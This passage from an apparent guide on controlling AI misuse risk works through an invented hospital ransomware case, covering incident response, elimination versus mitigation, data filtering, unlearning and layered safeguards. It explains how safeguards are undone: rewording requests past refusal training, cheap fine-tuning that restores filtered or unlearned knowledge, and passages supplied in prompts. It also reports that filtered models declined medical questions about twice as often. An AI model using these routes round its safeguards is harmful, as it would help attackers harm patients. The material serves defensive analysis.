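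*Network separation* still helps in those cases. If the booking system and the intensive care unit are on different networks, an attacker who gets into one can't easily reach the other. It fails when someone connects the two for convenience and forgets to disconnect them. A second login step, such as a code on the nurse's phone, also works without a patch. It stops attackers from logging in with only a password, which server updates don't prevent.

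*Rollback* returns a computer to its state before the attacker changed it. This ends the breach sooner, as long as that state doesn't contain the same flaw or the attacker's hidden access. "Rollback" can also mean that the company replaces a new model with the previous version. That would reduce the available skill, so it would act on the source.

#### Incident response

*Incident response* is the organised work of noticing an attack, containing it, removing the attacker and restoring normal service. It is a collection of controls with different functions and stages, and the team should split it up:

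- Software alerts the technicians to unreadable files, which detects the consequence.
- The technicians disconnect the infected computers, which mitigates the consequence.
- A manager sends waiting patients to another hospital, which mitigates the impact.
- The hospital tells the company, which closes the attacker's account and so mitigates further events.

The company's step is easy to leave out because each organisation tends to write a plan for itself. If the hospital doesn't know whom to call at the company, the attacker can use the same account against another hospital. Plans can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as when the technician with the only password is on holiday or the plan is stored on a computer the attacker has locked.

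### Impact: backups, emergency care, notification and compensation

In the hospital chain, 30% of breaches delay treatment. A control at this stage can lower that share, shorten the delays or reduce the harm they do. Hospitals, ambulance services, insurers and courts can all act here. They need to know which patients can't wait, but very little about the attack, because paper forms work equally well after a break-in, a power cut or a faulty update.

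CISA's *Tips & Guidance* advises organisations to keep encrypted backups offline and to test them regularly. An attacker who controls the network can lock a connected backup along with the original, and an untested backup may be incomplete. Where a backup acts in the chain depends on how it is used. If technicians use it to restore the breached server, it serves as a rollback and acts on the consequence. If doctors read allergies and test results from it while the server is still down, it acts on the impact.

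*Emergency care* during an attack means postponing non-urgent treatment and moving urgent patients to another hospital. It works only if a nearby hospital has room and hasn't been hit by the same attack. The hospital can measure its readiness in a drill by switching off the record system on one ward for a day and counting how many treatments start late.

*Notification* has different effects depending on who receives it and what they can do with it. Patients who learn that criminals have their records can watch for fraud. A neighbouring hospital that hears about the attack can check its own server, and that check acts on the consequence in the hospital's own chain. A letter that arrives four months later is of little use to either.

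*Compensation* can replace a patient's lost wages, but it can't restore the health she lost while she waited. Paying the criminals can finance more attacks, even if it looks like a quicker remedy for everyone. It also may not protect the hospital that pays, since CISA cites an industry report finding that 80% of victims who paid a ransom became targets again.

### Avoid, defend and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues use a similar chain to argue more broadly about where society should put its effort. Their chain has five links: the development of an AI capability, its diffusion to users, its use in a way that could cause harm, the initial harm, and the further impact. They call measures on the first two links *capability-modifying* and measures on the other three *adaptation*, which means reducing the expected harm while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them.

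| Link | Response | Hospital case | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Modify the capability | Leave attack code out of the training data | Source |
| Diffusion | Modify the capability | Offer the model only to checked customers | Source |
| Use | Avoid | Prosecute attackers so that fewer people try | Source or event |
| Initial harm | Defend | Update the server | Consequence |
| Impact | Remedy | Compensate patients and keep backup systems ready | Impact |

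*Avoiding* makes harmful use harder or less worthwhile for the user, *defending* makes it less likely to succeed, and *remedying* limits the damage if it does. One of their worked examples is an AI-assisted terrorist attack on critical infrastructure. They suggest international agreements on prosecution to avoid it, AI tools that find and repair flaws to defend against it, and backup power for hospitals to remedy it. They offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim that the measures work.

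Bernardi and colleagues' division doesn't match the four stages exactly. They count filters on requests and answers as capability-modifying because filters change the AI system rather than the society around it, but on the hospital chain a filter acts on the event. Their division helps a government see what it can do without the developers' cooperation, while the four stages show more precisely where a measure interrupts the harm.

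### Whether later stages matter more as models spread

Bernardi and colleagues argue that capability-modifying measures will weaken over time because training a model to a given level of skill keeps getting cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a claim by the company Mosaic two years later that it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. Some developers will release models without safeguards, and a government neither can nor should supervise every small developer.

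To illustrate the effect on the hospital with invented numbers, suppose the company's identity checks stop 80% of the 1,000 attempts. The remaining 200 lead to 200 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.6 cases of delayed treatment a year, down from 3. Another developer then releases an equally skilled model without checks, and half of the attackers switch to it. All 500 of their attempts go ahead, along with 100 through the first company, which makes 600 attempts and 1.8 cases. The company's checks still stop 80% of the attempts made through it, but they now prevent 1.2 cases a year instead of 2.4. By contrast, a backup system that halves the share of breaches that delay treatment will halve the number of cases whichever model the attackers use.

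The events of 2026 fit the first half of this argument, that earlier controls weaken. Just over six weeks after restricting Mythos Preview to its partners, Anthropic was predicting that many companies would soon have such models. By November, at least one group of attackers had an AI agent that could write exploits by itself. The second half is harder to support, because later controls don't become strong when earlier ones weaken, and the slow repairs after Project Glasswing suggest that some later controls are already overloaded.

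The main objection is that some impacts can't be repaired. If a patient dies because her operation came too late, no remedy can help her. Bernardi and colleagues concede that some risks threaten "permanent and irreversible damage" if a path to harm continues even for a short time.

For the hospital, this is a reason to act before the irreparable impact, though not necessarily at the source. Updating the server could save the patient's life, and so could moving urgent patients in time. The objection counts mostly against relying on measures that begin after the harm, such as compensation.

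The case for limiting capability is stronger where there are few chances to intervene between the event and an irreparable impact. If a model gave someone usable help with an engineered virus, the later controls would be vaccines and hospital beds, and many people could die before there were enough of either. Limits on such a skill are worth having even if they last only a few years, because defenders can use those years to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement limits on capability, and they think limits on the most advanced models of the day will stay feasible for longer than limits on a fixed level of skill. Their argument therefore gives hospitals a good reason to stop depending on the restraint of AI companies, though it gives those companies little reason to abandon it.

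### The grid of functions and stages

Haddon also arranged measures in a matrix. *A life course approach to injury prevention* describes one dimension as the phases before, during and after an injury, and the other as the person, the object that causes the injury, and the surroundings. For a car crash, good brakes go in the cell for the vehicle before the crash, and airbags go in the cell for the vehicle during it. A similar matrix for AI controls can use the four stages in place of his phases and the four functions in place of his other dimension.

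| | Source | Event | Consequence | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detect** | An identity check reveals a stolen business account | A monitor alerts staff when the model seems to be helping with an attack | Software alerts technicians when files become unreadable in bulk | A nurse checks a paper list for patients whose treatment is overdue |
| **Evaluate** | The company measures how often the model finds real flaws | Paid testers measure how often usable help gets past the classifiers | Security testers measure how many machines they can reach from one nurse's account | A drill measures how many treatments start late without computers |
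| **Mitigate** | The company offers the model only to checked customers | Refusal training and classifiers block most requests for attacks | The hospital updates its server and separates its networks | The hospital uses paper forms, moves urgent patients and compensates those it failed |
| **Eliminate** | The company deletes every copy of the model (scope: this model) | The scanning tool rejects every address outside a practice network (scope: scans with this tool) | The hospital takes a scanner off every network (scope: remote attacks on this scanner) | None |

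The company can fill most of the first two columns alone, and the hospital can fill most of the last two. If each listed only its own controls, it would see a half-empty grid, so they should fill it in together. The last cell is empty because every way of continuing treatment during an attack depends on something that can run out, such as staff, beds or time.

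## Deciding whether a control eliminates a risk or only reduces it

Every measure in the bottom row of the grid has a scope in brackets, and most of those entries would be false without it. A hospital that takes a scanner off every network eliminates remote attacks on that scanner, but a criminal can still get in through the old server. If the record listed only "remote attacks eliminated", the next reader might stop looking for them.

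### Four questions

Before recording that a control eliminates something, the team should answer four questions:

1. What exactly does the control remove: a source, an event, a consequence or an impact?
2. Does every pathway to the harm need the thing it removes?
3. Within what scope is it gone: this system, this company or the whole world?
4. Can it come back?

Unplugging the hospital scanner's network cable eliminates remote attacks on the scanner, because they all need a network connection. It only mitigates attacks on the scanner in general, because someone inside the building could still infect it from a memory stick. It also only mitigates breaches of the hospital, which has hundreds of other machines. All three classifications are correct, as long as the risk is stated for each.

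The connection can also come back. A technician might plug the cable in to install an update and forget to unplug it. The control can still count as elimination, but the entry should state the condition ("while disconnected"), and the hospital needs a way to notice if the connection returns. If the person the control is meant to stop can undo it himself, the control is only an obstacle, so it mitigates the risk rather than eliminating it.

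### When removing one thing is enough

Suppose a criminal can misuse the company's model only if the model has the skill, he has access to it, and he intends to attack. This is an AND branch, so completely removing any one of the three eliminates the risk. If the company and the police together cut skill, access and intent by 90% each, they greatly reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, because 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the misuse remains.

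A control eliminates the risk at an OR branch only if it removes every source. If two companies sell equally skilled models and one withdraws its model, a criminal can still use the other company's.

People often mistake the second kind of branch for the first because they don't ask whether the harm ever happens without the thing they plan to remove. Criminals locked hospitals' computers with ransomware long before language models could write it. Removing the model's skill would eliminate the attacks in the invented hospital case, which assumes that the attackers need the model, but it would only make break-ins at real hospitals rarer.

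### The order of preference in safety engineering

Safety engineers generally try to remove a danger before guarding against it. In workplaces, they use the *hierarchy of controls*, which ranks five kinds of measures from most to least reliable.

| Level | Café | Hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop serving hot drinks | Don't release the model |
| Substitution | Heat water on a gas hob | Sell a less skilled model |
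| Engineering controls | Fit a breaker that cuts the power | Block scans of computers that the customer hasn't registered |
| Administrative controls | Tell staff to dry their hands first | Require a reviewer to approve each scan |
| Personal protective equipment | Give staff rubber gloves | No close equivalent |

ISO 12100, the international standard for the safety of machinery, sets out three steps for reducing risk. A designer first makes the machine inherently safe, for example by removing a sharp edge. For the risks that remain, she adds guards and other protective devices, such as an emergency stop. She relies on information for use, such as warnings and manuals, only after those two steps. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same three steps from ISO/IEC Guide 51 and explain their order. A protective feature that is part of the product will probably keep working, whereas a guard can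 break or be removed, and people may not follow instructions.

The levels of the hierarchy don't correspond exactly to functions. A motor too weak to crush a finger is an inherently safe design, but it can still bruise one, so it mitigates the risk. Conversely, a physical barrier counts as an engineering control even when it eliminates contact within its scope.

It is also unclear how well the order carries over to AI. Ziosi and colleagues arrange AI measures from changes to the training data, to changes to the model, to safeguards around the model. Changes to the data look most like inherently safe design, but the researchers point out that they seem to work for scientific knowledge and not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. A developer therefore can't assume that the earliest measure is the most effective.

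### Elimination or reduction in the EU AI Act

Article 9(5) of the AI Act sets a similar order. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. A provider must first eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through the system's design and development. It must then, where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for risks it can't eliminate. Finally, it must give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system. The residual risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

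Because the first step requires elimination "or" reduction, a provider who could have eliminated a risk but only reduced it can argue that it complied. However, the second step refers to risks that "cannot be eliminated", which suggests that the provider should at least have considered elimination. The phrase "technically feasible" sets a demanding standard, since it doesn't mention cost. The Article requires elimination or reduction through the design of the system, which presupposes that a system will be built. Without that wording, "technically feasible" could in theory require a provider to abandon any dangerous system, because not building something is always feasible.

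These duties don't apply yet. Golpayegani and colleagues note that amendments to the Act entered into force in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date is for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and policing, and the second is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. In the hospital case, Article 9 wouldn't apply to the general-purpose model on its own, but it could apply to a high-risk system that someone builds with it.

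Article 5 goes further and bans some practices outright. Most of the bans have applied since February 2025, including the one on AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The 2026 amendments add bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

A ban can't make a practice impossible, so it may eliminate a risk for some people while only reducing it overall. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 employers use emotion recognition software, and after a ban 950 switch it off while 50 keep using it in secret. For employees at the 950 firms, the risk from that software is gone for as long as it stays off. Across all 1,000 firms, the ban has reduced the number of users by 95%. The residual risk comes from the 50 firms breaking the ban, any use that falls under its exceptions, and the chance that one of the 950 starts using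 the software again.

The threat of a fine, which can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, acts on the source by discouraging firms from using the software. It therefore makes sense to record the ban as mitigation, and to record elimination only for a particular product whose supplier has removed the feature. The ban also needs a control that detects violations, since a firm that breaks it has good reason not to report it.

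### Applying the test

The table applies the four questions to seven measures from the hospital case and lists the strongest claim the company could defend for each.

| Measure | What it removes | Can it come back? | Strongest defensible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build the model | One source | If the company builds it later | Eliminates misuse of this model |
| Build the model but don't release it | Customers' access | If someone leaks or steals it | Eliminates misuse by customers |
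| Remove the scanning tool | The model's ability to scan | If the model can write and run a scanner | Eliminates scans by a model that can only write text |
| Substitute a program with fixed replies | The ability to write anything new | If the company adds a language model | Eliminates attack code from this product |
| Filter the training data | Much of the knowledge | Through fine-tuning or text in the prompt | Mitigates |
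| Make the model unlearn | Easy access to the knowledge | Through a little fine-tuning | Mitigates |
| Train the model to refuse | Most willing answers | Through rewording or fine-tuning | Mitigates |

The first four measures each remove something, and an inspector can check that the model doesn't exist, that nobody outside the company has an account, or that the program has no code that connects to a network. But each measure eliminates only a narrow set of risks. A company that builds a model but keeps it for its own staff still has to guard against theft and against misuse by an employee.

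Removing a tool may not eliminate a risk, because the model may be able to replace the tool. If the company deletes the scanning tool but lets the model run code on a computer with internet access, the model can write a new scanner in a few lines. The company would have to remove the connection too. In the grid, a scanning tool that rejects every address outside a practice network counted as elimination, but that holds only if the address check has no faults. A practice network with no cable to the outside is better evidence that the risk has been eliminated.

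Replacing an AI system with a narrower one eliminates a risk only if the replacement can't do the harmful task at all. A booking program that chooses among twelve fixed replies can't write a cyberattack, but a small language model that is bad at hacking will sometimes succeed. Refusal training also only reduces risk, because the model keeps the skill. In the tests of Claude, many requests from people trying to get around the training still got through.

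Filtering and unlearning need a closer look, because developers describe both as taking knowledge out of a model.

### What filtering training data achieves

*Pretraining* is the first and largest phase of training, in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of examples. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Fine-tuning is a particular concern for *open-weight* models because anyone can download their weights and fine-tune them, and the developer can't recall a model once it is public.

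In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving dangerous text out of pretraining protects open-weight models better than measures that developers apply later. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used biology facts that are relevant to bioweapons but fairly harmless by themselves.

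The filter first searched each document for keywords such as "pathogen". The strictest version deleted every document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase. A weaker version ran a classifier on the flagged documents in the final phase and deleted only those it labeled relevant, which removed 4.96% of that phase's documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

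The standard multiple-choice test could overstate what the models knew, because a model that always chose the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model didn't see the choices side by side. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but still slightly above chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

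They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards applied after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly eroded *circuit breaking*, a safeguard applied after training that scrambles a model's internal signals on dangerous topics.

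Filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A criminal whose model can search the web might therefore not need it to have learned the information in training. Circuit breaking helped against supplied passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

So filtering fails the second question, because supplied text can get around it, and it also fails the fourth. It is still a strong mitigation, particularly if the information is hard to find.

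#### What it costs to undo a filter

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not a large amount of fine-tuning. They think finding good training text may be the harder part. Their biology text came from a larger collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing for one such attack costs about $50 for an attacker who already has the text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

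They also ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict how mutations affect a protein, but the models could also help someone design a dangerous virus, and they are usually open-weight. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering mattered more in the larger models. As size increased, the filtered models' predictions of mutation effects improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models' did on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The 36% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%.

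Fine-tuning on the missing viral sequences restored the performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, which is encouraging, but the missing sequences came from a public database. The lack of data would hardly slow down an attacker if anyone can download the virus's sequence.

#### Finer filters and active suppression

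A filter also misses some of what it is meant to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier finds 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant. It therefore discards a lot of harmless biology and still leaves 2% of the target. Even a small remainder can matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in them.

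Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, a model trained without the medical tokens was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The models trained without medical tokens scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology and showed no noticeable loss in most other subjects.

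Shilov and colleagues let the model learn the unwanted subject but confine it to a reserved set of weights, which they set to zero after training. One advantage is that what the model learns from mislabelled documents tends to end up in those weights too. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters the text and also trains the model against the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. Throughout pretraining, it follows every 50 ordinary steps with one that makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

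Both teams measured how much fine-tuning it takes to bring a model back to the level of one trained on all the data. The table gives the amounts in millions of tokens.

| Method | Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million weights | Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, about 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 | 0.15 (together with filtering) |
| Filtering alone | 85 to 92 | 0.10 |
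| Action throughout training | 92 | 2.09 (together with filtering) |

The figures are comparable only within a column, because the models, texts and attacks differ. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, active suppression made recovery take about 20 times as much training as filtering alone, and the advantage grew with the size of the model. But an attacker could still undo the suppression in their largest model with roughly a ten-thousandth of the approximately 20 billion tokens used to train it. At that point the model was still somewhat worse than a filtered one at answering medical questions, so it hadn't fully recovered. All of these methods only delay an attacker who holds the weights.

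None of these filtering experiments concerned hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. *No Safe Dose* (2026) gives some support for the point about general tendencies. It reports that image generators trained without any images classed as unsafe still produced unsafe ones, at a rate of 23.1% when the training set consisted of real web images. Finding software flaws probably falls between precise facts and general tendencies, since it requires both specific knowledge of attacks and general programming skill. The company in the hospital case might filter out attack code and still end up with a model that can reproduce much of what was removed.

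### Whether unlearned knowledge returns

*Unlearning* is meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that its internal signals on the unwanted subject become close to random while those on other subjects stay the same. This takes far less compute than training a new model without the material, and it can look more successful than filtering if the model is tested straight afterwards. But in experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Glarou and Jaggi, models were very bad at medicine after RMU, then recovered steeply in the first moments of fine-tuning.

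A model that quickly recovers knowledge after unlearning may have kept it, or may be learning it again. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to distinguish the two. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned it on some of them, and then asked about the others. The fine-tuning text didn't contain the answers to the second group, so a model that could now give them must have kept them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a recovery rate above 88% from their test.

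Unlearned knowledge can also return by accident. The same paper cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. For example, a hospital could fine-tune a model on its appointment letters and, without anyone noticing, restore a skill that the developer thought it had removed.

Newer unlearning methods are more durable, but not enough to change their place in the table. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that makes models relearn the material more slowly than several older methods do, though it falls short of retraining from scratch without the material. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method and a leading rival both weaken after one pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten text. The problem may be worse in larger models. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing RMU took about a thirteenth of the text needed to undo the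 removal of medical tokens, and the gap widened as models grew.

Whether it matters that fine-tuning can reverse unlearning depends on who can fine-tune the model. If the company keeps its weights secure and doesn't let customers fine-tune, an outside attacker has to rely on prompts, and unlearning may protect fairly well. It is still mitigation, because anyone who stole the weights could reverse it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that fragile measures can create unjustified confidence and lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. That is a good reason not to write "removed" in the record when "suppressed" is more accurate.

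### Why tests can't prove elimination

The company might instead try to prove elimination by testing. Suppose it trains its model to refuse requests for attacks, tries 3,000 requests that are representative of real ones, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

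(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

The model could therefore still fail in about 0.1% of cases, or up to 1,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't distinguish these possibilities. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about 3 million trials without a failure, and no finite number of trials could show that the rate is zero.

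The calculation also favors the company, because it assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones. A criminal will look for wording that works, and once he finds it he can use it every time. The failure rate for his requests might then be close to 100%, even if the true rate for requests like the tested ones is below 0.1%. Paid attackers help to find such wording, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a model could behave worse than attacks like theirs show.

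A test result also applies only to the version of the model the company tested. If the company later fine-tunes the model, it has to repeat the test.

This is why showing that a control eliminates a risk requires evidence about how the system works. An engineer can confirm that a scanner has no cable and no wireless card, or that a program has no code for opening a connection. Nobody can yet read a model's weights and confirm that no prompt will ever produce an attack. Inspections can still miss things, and Gipiškis and colleagues point out that formal safety engineering assumes that people make mistakes, so none of its steps gives absolute certainty. But it is much easier to check that a scanner has no connection than to check how a model will respond to every prompt a criminal might type.

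### When elimination is worth its cost

It makes sense to consider elimination first, because a danger that no longer exists doesn't need a monitor, a reviewer or a plan for when the monitor fails. It also can't get worse as attackers improve.

Withdrawing a model can also cause more harm than it prevents. Suppose misuse of the model causes 3 cases of delayed treatment a year, while hospitals' own security staff use it to prevent 5. (Both figures are invented.) Withdrawing the model would eliminate the 3 cases but bring back the other 5, leaving 2 more cases a year than before. Assessors who counted only misuse would still recommend withdrawal.

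Substitutes bring risks of their own. The café owner who moves to a gas hob removes the risk from the frayed cable but adds a risk of fire. If the hospital disconnects its scanner, staff may carry the images around on memory sticks, which can get lost or spread malicious software. A filtered model may still answer questions about the subject it was never trained on. One of Rathi and Radford's models, trained without medical text, gave a user the answer "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Refusal training could partly fix this, but the company would have to remember to add it. With that training, Rathi and Radford's best filtered models declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one did.

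Users may also move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, and the criminals will probably be among the first to switch.

Most of these drawbacks are smaller when the thing removed is narrow. O'Brien and colleagues removed facts about bioweapons without measurable damage to the model's performance on other subjects, whereas a model that can't find software flaws is of little use to a security engineer. The order of preference is therefore more useful for deciding which measures to consider first than for deciding which to choose. The company could refuse to build anything that helps people design viruses, and accept the loss to a few researchers. For hacking, it would probably do better to keep the model's skill, disconnect the scanning tool for customers it hasn't checked, and record the remaining safeguards as mitigation.

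## Calculating the risk that remains after several controls

Most of the controls in the hospital case only mitigate risk, so some remains after each one. The company and the hospital can estimate how much remains by including their controls in the calculation for the whole chain. Suppose they adopt one control at each of the last three links. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.

| Link | Control | Before | After |
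|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that get usable help | A classifier on the model's answers | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Attempts with usable help that lead to a breach | Patching | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Breaches that delay treatment | Backups | 0.3 | 0.1 |

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 0.05 cases of delayed treatment a year

The average falls from 3 cases a year to one every 20 years if the controls' effects are independent, meaning that each control works equally well whatever the others have let through.

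Together, the controls divide the risk by 10, 2 and 3, or by 60 in total. The number of cases each one prevents depends on which other controls are in place. The classifier prevents 2.7 cases a year if it is the only control, but only 0.45 if the hospital already patches its servers and keeps backups. If the owner of each control counted what it would prevent alone, the claims would add up to 6.2 cases a year, although only 3 would occur without any controls. Comparing controls by the factor they divide the risk by is safer.

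### When blocked users go elsewhere

The result of 0.05 assumes that blocked criminals give up. The classifier blocks 180 of the 200 attempts that would have received usable help. Suppose half of those 180 users get equal help from another company's model. Together with the 20 attempts that get past the classifier, 110 attempts now have usable help:

110 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 0.275 cases a year

This is five and a half times the earlier result. The classifier still blocks 90% of the harmful help from the company's own model, but total harmful help falls by only 45%.

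The company's model contributes to 0.05 cases a year, while the hospital faces 0.275. If the company reports only the first figure, it counts attacks that moved to other models as prevented. The hospital's true figure would be between the two if the other models were less skilled or had filters of their own.

### Layered defence

*Defence in depth* means using several protections so that if some fail, the others still keep people safe. Dung and Mai (2025) explain it in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* using psychologist James Reason's *Swiss cheese model*. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. In the hospital case, the classifier might miss a reworded request when the technicians haven't installed the latest patch and the backup is a month old.

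Chemical engineers use a numerical version called *layers of protection analysis*. They start with how often something goes wrong, multiply by the probability that each layer fails when it is needed, and compare the result with a target. For the hospital, this gives 3 × 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.05, as before. A safeguard counts as a separate layer only if it works independently of the other layers and of whatever caused the problem. An alarm and a shut-off valve that rely on the same sensor shouldn't be counted as two layers.

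*Unsafe at any AUC* criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random, when risk depends on how a system is built. This criticism applies most strongly to multiplying separately measured failure rates, because the calculation assumes that the holes line up only by chance, while the model itself leaves the reason open. A hospital that cuts its technical staff, for example, weakens several controls at once.

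### When multiplication is allowed

As in the original chain, the probabilities can be multiplied if each is measured only on the cases that got past the previous link. A control tested on all cases may perform differently on those that remain.

In the earlier example of merged pathways, experienced criminals made 100 of the 1,000 attempts and caused nine of the ten breaches. At the original rate of 0.2, they account for 20 of the 200 attempts that get usable help. Suppose the classifier blocks all 180 helped attempts by amateurs and none by experienced criminals. The rate of usable help falls from 0.2 to 0.02, as in the table. But the remaining 20 attempts would cause nine breaches, not the one expected from the original average of 0.05 breaches per helped attempt. If patching halves the nine breaches and a tenth of those that remain delay treatment, the result is 0.45 cases of delayed treatment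 a year, nine times the first estimate.

The same problem affects people who work with AI. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who identifies 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that identifies 70%, and calculates that together they miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. This is correct only if the assistant is equally likely to miss a hazard whether or not the researcher noticed it. The actual figure could be anywhere from 0%, if the assistant catches everything the researcher misses, to 20%, if it catches none of those hazards and so adds nothing to what the researcher finds alone. Measuring it requires testing both on the same hazards.

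### Two filters with a shared weakness

A *common-cause failure* happens when several controls fail together for the same reason. The usual way to calculate its effect is the *beta-factor model*. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the model to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. The model divides each component's failures into those that affect only that component and those that disable the whole group, and beta is the fraction of failures in the second category.

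Suppose the company has two filters that each miss 10% of attacks. If they are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Now suppose that a fifth of each filter's misses have a shared cause, so beta is 0.2:

- Shared misses: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- Each filter's other misses: 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.08
- Attacks that both filters miss: 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0264, or about 2.6%

A third filter of the same kind would lower the joint miss rate only to about 2.05%, compared with 0.1% for three independent filters. Adding more filters can't bring it below 2%, because the shared cause makes them all miss. *SAGE* (2026) states the general result that if the rate of shared misses exceeds the acceptable rate of joint misses, improving the individual layers can't show that the system meets the target. In this example, halving each filter's other misses would reduce the joint rate to about 2.2%, while halving the shared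 misses would reduce it to about 1.6%.

*SAGE* lists training data, underlying models, policies and infrastructure as things layers can share. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu, an Indian language, written in a different script. If the filter on requests can't read it, the filter on answers probably can't either, so miss rates measured in English give the wrong result for users in India.

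The mechanism that combines the filters can also fail. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta-factor model to three AI agents that vote on an answer, and notes that the voting rule is a single point of failure that adding agents can't fix. The company's filters similarly depend on software that cuts off an answer when either filter flags it. If that software fails 1% of the time, the share of attacks that get through rises from 2.6% to about 3.6%.

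The beta-factor model is rough because it assumes that a shared cause disables every filter, when it may disable only three out of five. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares models that match for every pair of components but differ for larger groups. A beta measured on two filters is therefore weak evidence of how five would behave.

For the hospital, a second filter with a beta of 0.2 would lower the yearly figure from 0.05 to about 0.013 if blocked users gave up. If half of them found equally useful help elsewhere, the figure would fall only from 0.275 to 0.257. In that case, the company would have little reason to buy another filter, even a fully independent one.

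### Hard cases

Two filters can also fail together without sharing a defect, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the attacks are easy and half are hard, and each filter misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. Each filter then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the filters fail independently within each group, both miss (0.02² + 0.18²) / 2 = 1.64% of attacks, more than the 1% you would get by multiplying the overall rates.

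This idea comes from research on ordinary software. According to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make separately developed programs fail together. Knight and Leveson measured such joint failures in practice.

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI safeguards fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reports a test of seven defences on one open-weight model, including text filters, a safety classifier and two probes of the model's internal signals. Every pair that the researchers could measure tended to fail together, and all seven failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, attributes most of the association to differences in how easily the undefended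 model produces each kind of harmful behaviour. The two probes were the pair most likely to share a defect, because they read the same network and learned from the same examples. They had the strongest association, but the same differences could explain most of it.

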